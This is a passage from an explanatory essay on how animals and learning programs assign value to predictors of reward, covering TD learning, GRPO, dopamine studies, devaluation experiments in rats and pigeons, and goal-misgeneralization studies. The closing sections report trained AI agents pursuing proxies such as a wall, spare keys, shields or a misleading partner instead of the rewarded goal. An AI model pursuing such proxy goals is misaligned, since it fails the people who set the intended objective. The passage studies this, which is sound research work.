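The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. RUDDER finished with a higher score than the program it was added to in 29 games and a lower one in 23. It helped most in games selected for their long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their network has trouble with very long sequences and that training it may not be worthwhile when rewards come quickly. The Atari version also kept a critic, which learned the value of the redistributed rewards.

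### Many updates can still mean little data

RUDDER's claim is compatible with Cheikhi and Russo's result that TD learning can need far less data than Monte Carlo estimation. Cheikhi and Russo compare estimates after each method has finished fitting a fixed set of recordings, while RUDDER's claim is about how many updates a learner needs to reach that point.

On the two-cue chain, a program could record a single trial and replay it a thousand times. Both cues would reach a value of almost exactly 1 from one trial's worth of data. On the web pages, a company could likewise run its update rule over the same visitor records as often as it liked. The 21-fold saving was in visitors, who cost money, while extra updates take only computing time.

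TD learning therefore works well when experience is hard to get but the learner can reuse it. It works much less well when the learner gets only one update from each trial, unless the learner already knows the later stages of the task from reaching them by other routes. If replay in the hippocampus does train stored values, it would let an animal make some of the extra updates while it rests.

Neither result deals with the errors that Xu et al. and Park et al. studied. Those errors may remain no matter how much data the program has. Park et al.'s one-step program performed badly on long locks even though the recordings covered every state evenly.

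### Grading the whole answer

Language models face long delays when they learn to solve mathematics or programming problems. A model can write thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a checker marks its answer right or wrong. A common training method uses a critic to estimate, at each token, how likely the answer is to succeed.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's score with the group's average. It usually divides the difference by the spread of the scores and applies the result to every token in the answer.

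Suppose a model writes 16 answers, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and gets four right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a right answer then gets a credit of about +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. These credits don't depend on the length of the answer, and since there are no stored values, no error passes from one to another.

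The disadvantage is that every step in an answer gets the same credit, whether it was good or bad. If a model reasons correctly for 2,000 tokens and then makes an arithmetic error, all 2,000 get the same penalty as the error. The program can only favor good steps because they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and it takes many samples to detect that difference. It also learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will get every answer wrong in about 85% of groups of 16.

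Giving up the critic may do relatively little harm here, partly because data from different answers are hard to pool. Two long answers rarely share exactly the same text up to a given point, so they seldom pass through the same state. A critic can therefore pool data from partial answers only by generalising across similar ones, and it may generalise wrongly. It is also easy to ask a language model the same question 16 times, while a rat or a robot can't usually return to exactly the same situation.

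Some developers have nevertheless brought the critic back, as in VAPO, a 2025 method. A good critic could give the 2,000 correct tokens some credit and penalize the slip. Whether the critic is worth the trouble depends on how accurate it is over long answers. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem for robots and mazes.

### Learning backwards from a reward

Animals may also have a way to learn that doesn't pass value back along a chain. Neuroscientists usually think that dopamine carries a prediction error much like the one in TD learning. According to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, a large body of evidence supports this view, including recordings of dopamine neurons and experiments that control them with light.

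Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different account in *Science* in 2022. In their model, ANCCR, an animal that receives a meaningful reward looks back at what came before it. The animal stores how often the cue precedes the reward and uses this to work out how often the reward should follow the cue.

These can be very different numbers. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sugar arrives 10 times, always just after the tone. The tone precedes 100% of the rewards, but reward follows only 10% of the tones. The model gets from one number to the other with Bayes' rule:

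P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Here that is 100% × 10/100, or 10%. The model still stores a number for the cue, but this number describes how the cue relates to a particular reward. The animal combines it with the current reward rate to make a prediction. If the sugar becomes rarer, the prediction falls even though the stored number stays the same.

The model also makes the unusual prediction that an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rarer. The animal's estimates of the reward rate and of the link between cue and reward should reflect the same stretch of past experience, but it updates the rate continuously and the link only when a reward arrives. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one therefore has to change the link ten times as much.

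Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this in thirsty mice. A short tone came just over a second before each drop of sugar water, and the time between trials differed from group to group. The mice showed that they had learned by licking when they heard the tone. Multiplying the trials by the time between them gives the approximate training time:

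| Time between trials | Average trials to learn | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were 30 seconds to ten minutes apart, the mice took about the same total time to learn, regardless of the number of trials. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate should need about the same number of trials at each spacing, so the ten-minute group should have taken about ten times as long as the one-minute group. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group as in the one-minute group. The constant-time rule did not hold when trials were an hour apart. At that spacing, the model behind the rule predicts that the mice would learn in 1.3 trials.

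Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had six trials a day, one minute apart, learned no faster per trial than mice that had 50, so tiredness and a night's rest between sessions can't explain the difference. Leaving them in the chamber for another 55 minutes after the last trial didn't help. Adding other tones between widely spaced trials didn't slow learning. When mice got chocolate milk between trials, they needed 12 trials to learn about the sugar. This was far fewer than the 27 expected if all rewards counted equally, but slightly more than expected if only sugar counted.

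### How TD learning might survive

Defenders of TD learning, including Qian and colleagues in 2025, argue that a fair test must give the learner a good representation of the time between trials. That time can also have a stored value. If sugar comes every 30 seconds, an animal already expects it soon just from being in the chamber, so the tone raises expectations only a little. If sugar comes every ten minutes, the same tone raises expectations more and produces a larger prediction error. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* also compares the reward rate during a cue with the rate in the chamber as a whole, but argues that models built from separate trials can't predict how much an animal will respond.

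Burke and colleagues tested a TD model that gave value to the time between trials, but it did not reproduce their results. It came much closer when they made its learning rate proportional to the time between rewards. On a standard measure of fit, the adjusted model had about one-sixteenth as much support as ANCCR, and the original had practically none.

So most of the difference comes from the learning rate, which the TD rule doesn't specify. ANCCR has the advantage of predicting how the rate should change, while the adjusted model takes that change as given. ANCCR also better matched the size of the dopamine response after learning, which was larger when trials were further apart. Still, the spacing data are much stronger evidence against TD learning at a fixed rate than against TD learning in general.

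Experiments on unlearning distinguish the accounts more clearly. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), a preprint from the same laboratory, mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, was followed by sugar half the time. Jeong and colleagues then stopped giving sugar after A. One group of mice now heard only A, while a second group also heard B, which was still followed by sugar half the time. Both groups stopped licking in response to A. The experimenters next stopped giving sugar after B too, and finally restored it after both tones.

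The first group started licking for A again within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned the response. In a basic TD model, A's value falls to 0 in both groups, so both should have to learn again from the beginning. According to ANCCR, the groups differed because the second group received rewards that A had not preceded, which weakened the link from sugar back to A. The first group received no rewards that could have changed that link.

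A TD model can explain the first group's quick recovery if the animal infers that it is in a new, hidden situation where A is worthless. The animal then keeps A's old value and uses it again when sugar returns. One such model also predicted the second group's slow recovery, because still hearing tone B with sugar would suggest that the old situation applied.

Jeong and colleagues used a third group of mice to test this explanation. Like the first group, these mice heard only A, without sugar, for several days. Over the following days, they heard only B, with sugar half the time. They were then slow to relearn A but quick to relearn B, as ANCCR predicts. If they had already stored A's value under the old situation, the later rewards should not have changed it. In another experiment, using light to suppress dopamine when sugar followed B protected the memory of A, so the reward seems to trigger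 the unlearning.

This is the best evidence so far for learning backwards, because the timing of the rewards distinguishes ANCCR from a family of prediction-error models. However, it comes from the laboratory that developed ANCCR, so other groups have reason to repeat the work with their own versions of TD learning.

A finding in rats also counts against the idea that dopamine simply adds value to cues, though it doesn't support ANCCR in particular. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters activated dopamine neurons while rats learned how events were related. The earlier cues became linked to the events that followed but gained no value. A planner could use such links whether it learned them forwards or backwards.

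None of this shows that animals can cross long delays by looking back. Burke and colleagues varied the time between rewards from 30 seconds to an hour, but the sugar always came just over a second after the tone began. Testing the claim about delay would require lengthening the gap between tone and sugar while keeping the time between rewards the same. A TD learner that passed value through each moment of the gap would need more trials as the gap grew, while the success of a learner that looked back from the reward would depend on how long it could remember the tone.

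That memory may be a serious limit, since Lieberman's rats could bridge a long delay only when some event had marked their choice.

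## How long animals pursue a predictor after its outcome has changed

Animals might learn a predictor's value link by link or by looking back from the reward. Either way, the argument about proxy goals depends on how animals behave after the outcome changes. An animal that looks up a stored value should keep pursuing the predictor for a while, but one that recalculates the value should stop at once.

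### A test without the reward

Outcome devaluation separates the two. Morrison and colleagues, whose rats had learned that a lever came before sugar water, ran the test in four steps:

1. The rats trained for 7 or 15 daily sessions, with sugar water after every appearance of the lever.
2. In its home cage, with no lever in sight, each rat drank sugar water for 20 minutes and then got an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.
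3. Two days later, the rat returned to the training chamber. The lever came out 20 times, but no sugar water followed.
4. A few hours after that, the rat had another chance to drink sugar water at home. Many drank none, which confirmed the aversion.

Half of the 48 rats served as controls. They had the same sugar water and injections, but their illness came a day before the drink, so they had no reason to associate the drink with illness.

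The third step leaves out the reward because otherwise both kinds of learner would change their behaviour. A rat that got sugar water after the lever would taste it, dislike it and lower the lever's stored value by ordinary TD learning. Without the sugar water, a rat can work out that the lever no longer leads to anything it wants only by combining what it learned earlier, that the lever leads to sugar water and that sugar water is now disgusting. But missing rewards also lower stored values, so Morrison and colleagues analysed only the first ten trials and compared the rats with controls that had missed the same rewards.

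A rat that plans should approach the lever less than the controls do, while a rat that relies on look-up should approach it about as much as they do. The rats in the devalued group pressed the lever more than they had in training. They also visited the receptacle less, though this decrease was not quite statistically significant.

Nearly all the change came from the 12 rats in the devalued group that had been more drawn to the receptacle. The 12 more drawn to the lever pressed it about as much as before. In the devalued group, a rat's behaviour in training explained 40% of the variation in how far it later shifted towards the lever, compared with almost none among the controls.

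Stored value explains why the sign-trackers didn't stop, but not why the goal-trackers pressed more, since the lever had not become any better. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the extra pressing may have made up for the lost visits to the receptacle, since a rat that no longer waits there has time for something else. If so, the goal-trackers had probably also stored some value on the lever, which affected their behavior only once the receptacle stopped competing with it.

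The sign-trackers also kept visiting the receptacle, which may itself have become a valued predictor. A rat that approaches the place where reward arrives is therefore not necessarily thinking about the reward.

### Some rats adjust less than others

In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), Nasser, Chen and colleagues ran the devaluation test before they knew which rats were sign-trackers. They taught rats that a light came before food pellets. Then, in the home cages, they paired the pellets with illness for about half of the rats. They tested the rats with the light alone, then trained them all with a lever and sugar water to see which would sign-track.

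Over the first four trials of the test, the rats spent these shares of the time at the food cup while the light was on:

| Later behaviour with the lever | No devaluation | After devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-trackers | 43% | 46% |
| Other rats | 51% | 26% |

The rats that later became sign-trackers had not adjusted at all, even though the test measured visits to the food cup, not approach to the cue. This matches what Morrison and colleagues saw at the receptacle, and it suggests that some rats rely more on stored value whatever they are approaching. But the relation was weak, as behaviour in the test explained only 15% of the variation in later sign-tracking among the 28 rats whose food had been devalued.

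Rode, Moghaddam and Morrison (2020), in *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like*, compared 32 adolescent rats with 39 adults. Adolescent rats are more sensitive to rewards than adults, yet they sign-track less. Devaluation sharply reduced the adolescents' visits to the food cup, which should not have happened if they sign-track less because they put the same kind of stored value on the cup instead of the lever. They also pressed the lever more, as the rats in 2015 had. After devaluation, the adults visited the food cup less but did not change how much they pressed. Pressing therefore does not always rise after devaluation, but it did not fall in either experiment.

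If Daw and colleagues are right that stored values take over as a task becomes familiar, more training should make animals more likely to keep pursuing a predictor after its outcome loses value. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, using rats trained with food pellets. Each rat could eat those pellets for an hour before one test and ordinary chow before another. It was full both times, but only eating the pellets reduced its appetite for pellets in particular.

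After five training sessions, the 15 goal-trackers approached the lever and food cup less after eating their fill of pellets, but the 19 sign-trackers did not. After 17 sessions, the goal-trackers still adjusted their behavior, and the sign-trackers also spent less time at the lever. The change in the sign-trackers was modest, and fell just short of significance when Keefer and colleagues also counted visits to the food cup. But it went in the opposite direction to what Daw and colleagues' account would suggest.

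Over the same weeks, many of the goal-trackers had gradually started approaching the lever. These rats approached it less when they no longer wanted pellets, although Keefer and colleagues had expected them to become inflexible as their behavior shifted. A rat can evidently approach a predictor because of the outcome it currently expects.

Illness gave a different result from fullness. Keefer and colleagues trained another 38 rats for 17 sessions, then paired the pellets with illness twice in the rats' home cages. The sign-trackers approached as much as before, while the other rats approached less. Keefer and colleagues think the results differ because a rat that has eaten its fill is still full when the lever appears, whereas a rat that was made ill has to connect the lever with an illness it had days earlier in another place.

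### Experiments in which sign-tracking fell

If rats have difficulty connecting an illness in one place with a lever in another, making them ill in the training chamber should help. Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020) tried this in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, first pairing pellets with illness twice in transport boxes and then continuing the pairings in the training chamber. In the first experiment, eight rats had these pairings and eight got harmless injections after the pellets.

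On their first day of pairings in the chamber, the rats ate more pellets than they had the day before in the boxes, so their aversion had not fully carried over. A few days later, they ate almost nothing in the chamber, and when the lever came out they pressed it much less than the controls did.

Amaya and colleagues found that a dislike of the chamber alone could not explain the fall in sign-tracking. They tested this by making other rats ill in the chamber without giving them pellets. They also compared illness inside and outside the chamber, and found that sign-tracking fell only when the rats' aversion to the pellets carried over to the chamber.

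Duffer, Gillis and Morrison (2023), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens*, found an even clearer fall in responding. They gave rats pellets in the training chamber and then made them ill, repeating this until the rats refused every pellet, which usually took four or five rounds. Sign-tracking and goal-tracking then both dropped to near zero. In the nucleus accumbens, a brain area involved in motivation, the cells that normally fire when the lever appears responded much less within the first five trials. The devaluation test was part of a study of only 11 rats, but Morrison co-wrote both this study and the 2015 one, so a difference between laboratories doesn't fully explain the different results.

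| Experiment | Training sessions | How the food lost its worth | Lever approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | 7 or 15 | Illness once, in the home cage | Rose, with no change in sign-trackers |
| Rode and colleagues, adults | 7 | Illness once, in an empty cage | No change |
| Keefer and colleagues | 5 | Eating to fullness just before the test | No fall in sign-trackers |
| Keefer and colleagues | 17 | Eating to fullness just before the test | Fell in sign-trackers |
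| Keefer and colleagues | 17 | Illness twice, in the home cage | No fall in sign-trackers |
| Amaya and colleagues | 12 | Repeated illness, ending in the training chamber | Fell |
| Duffer and colleagues | 7 | Illness four or five times, in the training chamber | Fell to near zero |

Illness reduced sign-tracking only when it occurred in the training chamber. The experiments in the chamber also used more pairings, so the table alone can't show whether the place or the number of pairings made the difference, but the direct comparison by Amaya and colleagues suggests it was the place.

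These falls in lever pressing are a problem for the view that sign-tracking depends only on looking up a stored value. The lever never appeared while the rats were learning to dislike the pellets, so its stored value could not have fallen. Rats that pressed less from the start of the test must have used some link between the lever and the pellets.

But place doesn't explain everything. Nasser and colleagues made their rats ill in their home cages and later offered them 50 pellets in the training chamber. Among rats whose pellets had been devalued, sign-trackers ate three on average and the others ate one or two, so both groups' aversion had carried over to the chamber. Keefer and colleagues found the same. A rat may refuse a pellet it can smell and taste even if the lever didn't remind it that pellets are bad. That would explain why sign-trackers refused the pellets but kept responding to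 the lever. Yet the other rats, made ill in the same place, did respond less to the signal. Some animals seem to carry a lesson from one setting to another more readily than others.

It is also unclear whether sign-trackers catch up completely with goal-trackers when the illness happens in the chamber. Derman and colleagues (2018) made rats ill in the training chamber and found that the rats then approached the lever less. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (2019) points out that this experiment had no goal-trackers, so nobody could tell whether they would have adjusted more.

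Laboratories also use different cutoffs to classify rats as sign-trackers. They score each rat from −1, if it goes only to the food, to +1, if it goes only to the lever. Morrison and colleagues set the cutoff at −0.47, Rode and colleagues at 0, Keefer and colleagues at 0.33, and Nasser and colleagues at 0.5. A rat that scored 0.2 would therefore be a sign-tracker in the first two studies but not in the other two.

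### When the food stops, and when approach cancels it

Devaluation leaves the link between predictor and outcome in place. An experimenter can also break the link by no longer giving food (*extinction*), or reverse it by cancelling the food whenever the animal touches the predictor (*omission*).

In *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon* (Williams and Williams, 1969), pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck prevented the food from being delivered. Each peck also turned off the light, and that change might itself have been rewarding, but a further experiment controlled for it and showed that it did not account for the pecking. Pigeons will also peck a lit key at one end of a chamber when food is coming at the other end, and Amaya and colleagues note that the birds lose food by doing so.

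Animals may keep pursuing a cue because its value triggers approach whatever the approach leads to, as in the theory of misbehaving value, or because they fail to learn the new rule. Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, found evidence against the second explanation by filming rats instead of only counting lever presses. After 12 training sessions, 20 rats had five sessions of omission and another 20 had five sessions of extinction. The lever that had predicted food appeared 25 times in each session.

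Under omission, most of the rats stayed at the lever at least 80% of the time, while under extinction they mostly left it alone by the fifth session. Recording only presses would have missed this difference, because pressing fell by similar amounts in the two groups. The rats under omission bit and grabbed the lever less, and instead sniffed it, looked at it or touched it lightly. A press took 25 grams of force, so they could do all this and still get the pellet.

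The rats under omission had learned the new rule well enough to press less, and had mostly found a way to keep engaging with the lever and still get the food. Food still followed the lever whenever the rat didn't press it, so a TD learner would also have kept much of the lever's value. Under extinction, food never came, so the value should have fallen towards 0. Omission is therefore a poor example of an outdated value, because the lever still predicted food. The rats stayed with it for that reason or because approach is innate.

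The films also raise a doubt about the devaluation experiments. Amaya et al. and Duffer et al. measured sign-tracking by counting lever presses, so their rats could have kept sniffing the lever after they stopped pressing it. Duffer et al. also recorded a fall in the brain's response to the lever, which makes this less likely.

Sign-trackers take longer than goal-trackers to stop responding to a cue once food no longer follows it. Townsend and Smith cite a 2019 experiment that found this, and Morrison and colleagues cite two others. In a single extinction session of 25 trials, Duffer and colleagues also saw sign-trackers' brain responses decline slightly more slowly. This fits the idea that goal-trackers check their expectation of food against what happens, while sign-trackers keep responding until a stored value fades. Both kinds of rat eventually stop, so they differ in how quickly they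 do so.

### Pigeons that choose better signals over more food

Pigeons will also give up food for a signal that reliably predicts it, even when the signal's outcome has not changed. In *Suboptimal Choice Behavior by Pigeons* (2010), Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall let pigeons choose between two options. The first produced one colour on 20% of trials, and food always followed it. On the other 80%, it produced a different colour and no food. The second option produced one of two colours, and food followed either one half the time. The birds strongly preferred the first option, although it gave food on 20% of trials instead of 50%.

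In *Maladaptive Choice Behaviour by Pigeons*, Zentall and Stagner (2011) varied the amount of food that two options gave. One gave ten pellets on 20% of trials and nothing on the rest, for an average of two pellets per trial. The other always gave three. The pigeons chose the first option about 80% of the time, even though it gave less food on average.

In the 2010 experiment, a plain TD learner would store a value of 1 for the colour that always brought food and 0 for the one that never did. Weighting these by how often each colour appeared, it would value the first option at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.2, and the second at 0.5, so it would correctly choose the second. Storing values on predictors is therefore not enough to explain why the birds preferred the first.

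Zentall proposes that the birds choose by the value of each option's best signal and give little weight to how often it appears. By that rule, the first option's best signal is worth 1 and the second's is worth 0.5. Another explanation is that the birds want to know what is coming, which they can learn only from the first option's colours. But information alone doesn't easily explain why the birds are indifferent to the colour for no food, which is just as informative as the colour for food.

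The birds might also learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Suppose a bad surprise moves a stored value r times as far as a good one of the same size. If this applies only when the colour appears, the first option's value settles at

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8r) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4r)

This is above 0.5 only if r is less than a quarter. If the bird also underweights disappointment when food fails to arrive, it overrates the second option's colours as well, and their value settles at 1 ÷ (1 + r). That is higher than the first option's value for every r above 0, so the bird would choose correctly. General optimism therefore can't explain the preference, and the bias would have to be specific to the signals.

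Whichever explanation is right, a bird that always picks the first option misses three-fifths of the food it could have had. The signal it seeks is always followed by food, so the bird isn't treating the signal as valuable in the absence of food. Like the pecking pigeons, it pursues an accurate predictor and gets less food as a result.

### The salt lever

Some of the strongest evidence against pure storage comes from an experiment in which a cue became attractive before its outcome had ever been pleasant. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats with two levers. One lever was followed by a sugar solution, delivered into the rat's mouth through a tube, and the other by an intensely salty solution that rats find disgusting. The rats approached the sugar lever and kept away from the salt lever.

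Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that left them short of sodium, a state they had never been in before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and gnawed it, although no solution came and strong salt had always tasted unpleasant to them.

A value stored from past experience would have been negative. TD learning could not have raised it, because the rats approached the lever before they tasted the salt again. They also could not have stored a separate value for times when they needed salt, because they had never needed it before.

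*Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (2012) describes a cue's pull as its learned value multiplied by the animal's current bodily need. If a food cue has a learned value of 0.8, its pull is 0.8 when need is 1 and zero when need is 0. A rat could therefore store one number per cue and still lose interest when full. But if the learned value is −0.8, no positive level of need can make the cue attractive, and a stronger need makes it more repellent.

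The rat must have stored something more specific, such as that this lever comes before a salty taste. When the lever appeared, its brain could then value that taste according to its current need for sodium. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain works out a cue's pull in this way each time the animal meets the cue. This is a very short form of planning, because the rat needs a model with only one link, from lever to taste. It doesn't have to compare routes or consider whether touching the lever will achieve anything, which it didn't.

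This also helps explain why sign-trackers sometimes fail to adjust. Rats have a built-in appetite for salt when they lack sodium, so the value of the salty taste changes without any learning. A rat that fell ill after eating pellets in its home cage has to learn that pellets are now bad, then recall this in the training chamber, where pellets have only ever been good. The lever may bring the outcome to mind in both cases, but the rat may remember the pellets as they were before the illness, and that memory would be as out of date as a stored value.

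The satiety results only partly fit this explanation. Fullness is also a bodily state, so it should have reduced sign-tracking early in training, but Keefer and colleagues found a reduction only after 17 sessions. Other laboratories have found that sign-tracking persists despite satiety even after long training. Salt hunger is an extreme need, so its effect may be easier to detect than that of an hour's free eating. Rats may also combine a stored value with one they work out on the spot, and perhaps only a large change in the latter can outweigh the stored value.

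### How long the pursuit lasts

The devaluation tests are too short to measure how long an outdated value lasts. Morrison and colleagues analysed ten appearances of the lever over about 11 minutes. Keefer and colleagues also used ten, and Amaya and colleagues used five before bringing back the pellets. The tests had to be short because the rat learns from every trial without food. They can show that a rat did not adjust at once, but not that it would have kept responding to the lever for another hour.

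Extinction gives a rough upper limit on how long animals pursue a predictor that no longer leads to anything. In the experiment by Townsend and Smith, rats had nearly stopped approaching the lever after five daily sessions, or 125 appearances of the lever without food. If the lever's value had fallen to a tenth of its original level by then, the learning rate would have been about 0.02 per trial. At that rate, a rat could waste effort on the lever for several days, but not indefinitely. If the outcome has become unpleasant, pursuit should end at least as quickly once the animal encounters that outcome again. In the experiment by Amaya and colleagues, pressing stayed low when the pellets returned.

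Animals can pursue a predictor for much longer if it still sometimes leads to reward. Townsend and Smith's rats were still at the lever on the fifth day of omission and showed little sign of leaving. The pecking pigeons and the pigeons that chose the better signal lost food in the same way, because experience kept renewing the predictor's value. Animals persisted longest and lost the most food in these cases, but not because they failed to notice that the predictor had stopped working, since it still led to reward some of the time.

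The number of extinction trials also measures only an animal's exposure to the predictor, not the time it spends away from it. Morrison's rats went without the lever for a few days between training and test. The lever's value might last for months if the animal never encountered it again, but these experiments did not test that.

The rats in the devaluation tests also gave up almost nothing by pressing the lever, because the chamber was otherwise empty. Their pressing therefore doesn't show that they would have chosen the lever over something they still wanted. A fairer test would offer both at once and prevent the animal from learning while it chose. Researchers can't turn off a rat's learning that precisely, but a programmer can freeze a program's stored values and then move the reward.

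## Whether deep reinforcement-learning agents keep valuing predictors

Researchers have tested deep reinforcement-learning agents in two ways. Some moved the reward away from something that always accompanied it in training, to see which of the two the agent goes to. Others lowered the reward, let the agent discover this in one small part of its environment, and checked whether its behaviour changed everywhere else. The second test is closer to outcome devaluation in rats.

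### A coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level. The program learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that uses an actor and a critic.

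After 200 million steps, Langosco and colleagues stopped training the program and tested it on levels with the coin in random places. It still dodged the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a program keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

The program still picked up many coins, because they often lay in its path. To find out whether it was aiming for them, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the coin invisible in some tests. Its program earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) compared another trained program with a crude player that just kept moving or jumping to the right. The trained program got the coin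 in 59.1% of 50,000 levels and the crude player in 55.5%, a difference that may only mean the trained program was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained program kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

The coin may have somewhat influenced the program's behavior in the original experiment, since the program missed it less often than one that ignored it completely would have.

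### What the critic valued

Langosco and colleagues also recorded the value the critic gave to 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. Having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

The high value at the end is limited evidence on its own, because a critic that predicted only the coin reward would also have given high values near the end of a training level. A character there had passed most of the enemies, so it was more likely to get the reward. Discounting had little effect, since the discount factor was 0.999 and a reward 35 steps away kept about 97% of its weight. The better evidence is that the value stayed high there when the coin was missing and no reward was coming.

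A map of the pixels that most affected the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Langosco and colleagues caution that the map is hard to interpret and that the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

They then let the character walk through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. But the actor kept running to the right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. An actor that steered toward the critic's highest estimates would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through.

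So the critic had learned to value touching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Neither had learned to go for the coin. They learned different proxies even though they shared most of a neural network and trained on the same levels.

### Stored value or ambiguous data

This experiment is unusually direct evidence that a deep network can store value on a predictor, but weaker evidence that the stored value made the program ignore the coin. PPO uses the critic during training to judge whether a move turned out better than expected, but the actor chooses moves without it. At test, the actor ran away from the place the critic valued most, so it can't have been following the critic's values. The critic's preference for the wall may have influenced the actor during training, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

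The training data are a bigger problem for the stored-value explanation. The coin was next to the wall in every training level, so a program that pursued the wall would have earned exactly the same rewards as one that pursued the coin. Those rewards would not have led a learner that used Monte Carlo estimates, or a planner that stored no values, to favor the coin either. If the planner's model had learned that reward comes at the wall, the planner would have planned a good route there and followed it.

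CoinRun is therefore like the case of the chimpanzee that finds white chips in a building with no vending machine.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data left it ambiguous whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was a mistake by that standard.

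Even a system with no reward can make this kind of error. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating an expression with two unknown variables. In each, the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. When Gopher then had to work out 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Gopher had no value function for the task and received no reward for asking questions, but in all ten examples the computer had asked first.

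### Keys with nothing left to open

A key is more like a conditioned reinforcer than a wall is. Langosco and colleagues built a maze containing keys and chests. The program earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up a key, but earned nothing for picking up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

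The program usually collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displayed in the top right corner, while chests remained unopened. Stocking up in case of need might explain why it collected all the keys, but not why it pursued the pictures.

Wolfe's chimpanzee Moos worked much less for chips when he already had 30. The program would have needed to learn something similar, that a key's worth depends on how many keys it holds and how many chests are left. It couldn't learn this in training because keys were always scarce. It had, however, picked up many keys without earning an immediate reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the program learned to collect keys partly because key pickups gave it more frequent signs of progress than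 opened chests did. This is close to the reason for storing value on predictors at all. But their critic analysis covers a different game, CoinRun, so it doesn't show how much value the critic gave to a spare key.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar failure with shields. In their grid game, a program gained 1 point for an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster. A shield protected it from one collision, which destroyed both the monster and the shield. One program trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Once the monsters were gone, programs trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields no faster than a random player.

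The program with the short training had enough information to tell the goals apart, because it had earned points for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields had lost it few points while monsters were around. So an agent can keep pursuing a proxy through training even when the data are not completely ambiguous, if doing so loses little reward.

In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the predictor was a partner. A program had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the program still followed and lost points at each wrong sphere. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. An animal would gradually learn that following no longer brought reward, but the program's training was over, and it had not learned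 to stop following when it lost points.

### How many exceptions a program needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the program missed it far less often in the tests, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Their program then went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

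The improvement supports the explanation that the training data had been ambiguous. The learning method was the same, and the critic still stored values. The end of the level also still predicted reward very well, since the coin was fixed there in 98% of the levels. But the program had now sometimes reached the end and received no reward, and it could predict when this would happen from the coin's position.

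A few exceptions are not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained programs to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they widened the region in which the cheese could appear, the programs kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because cheese near the corner is still easy to find by going there first.

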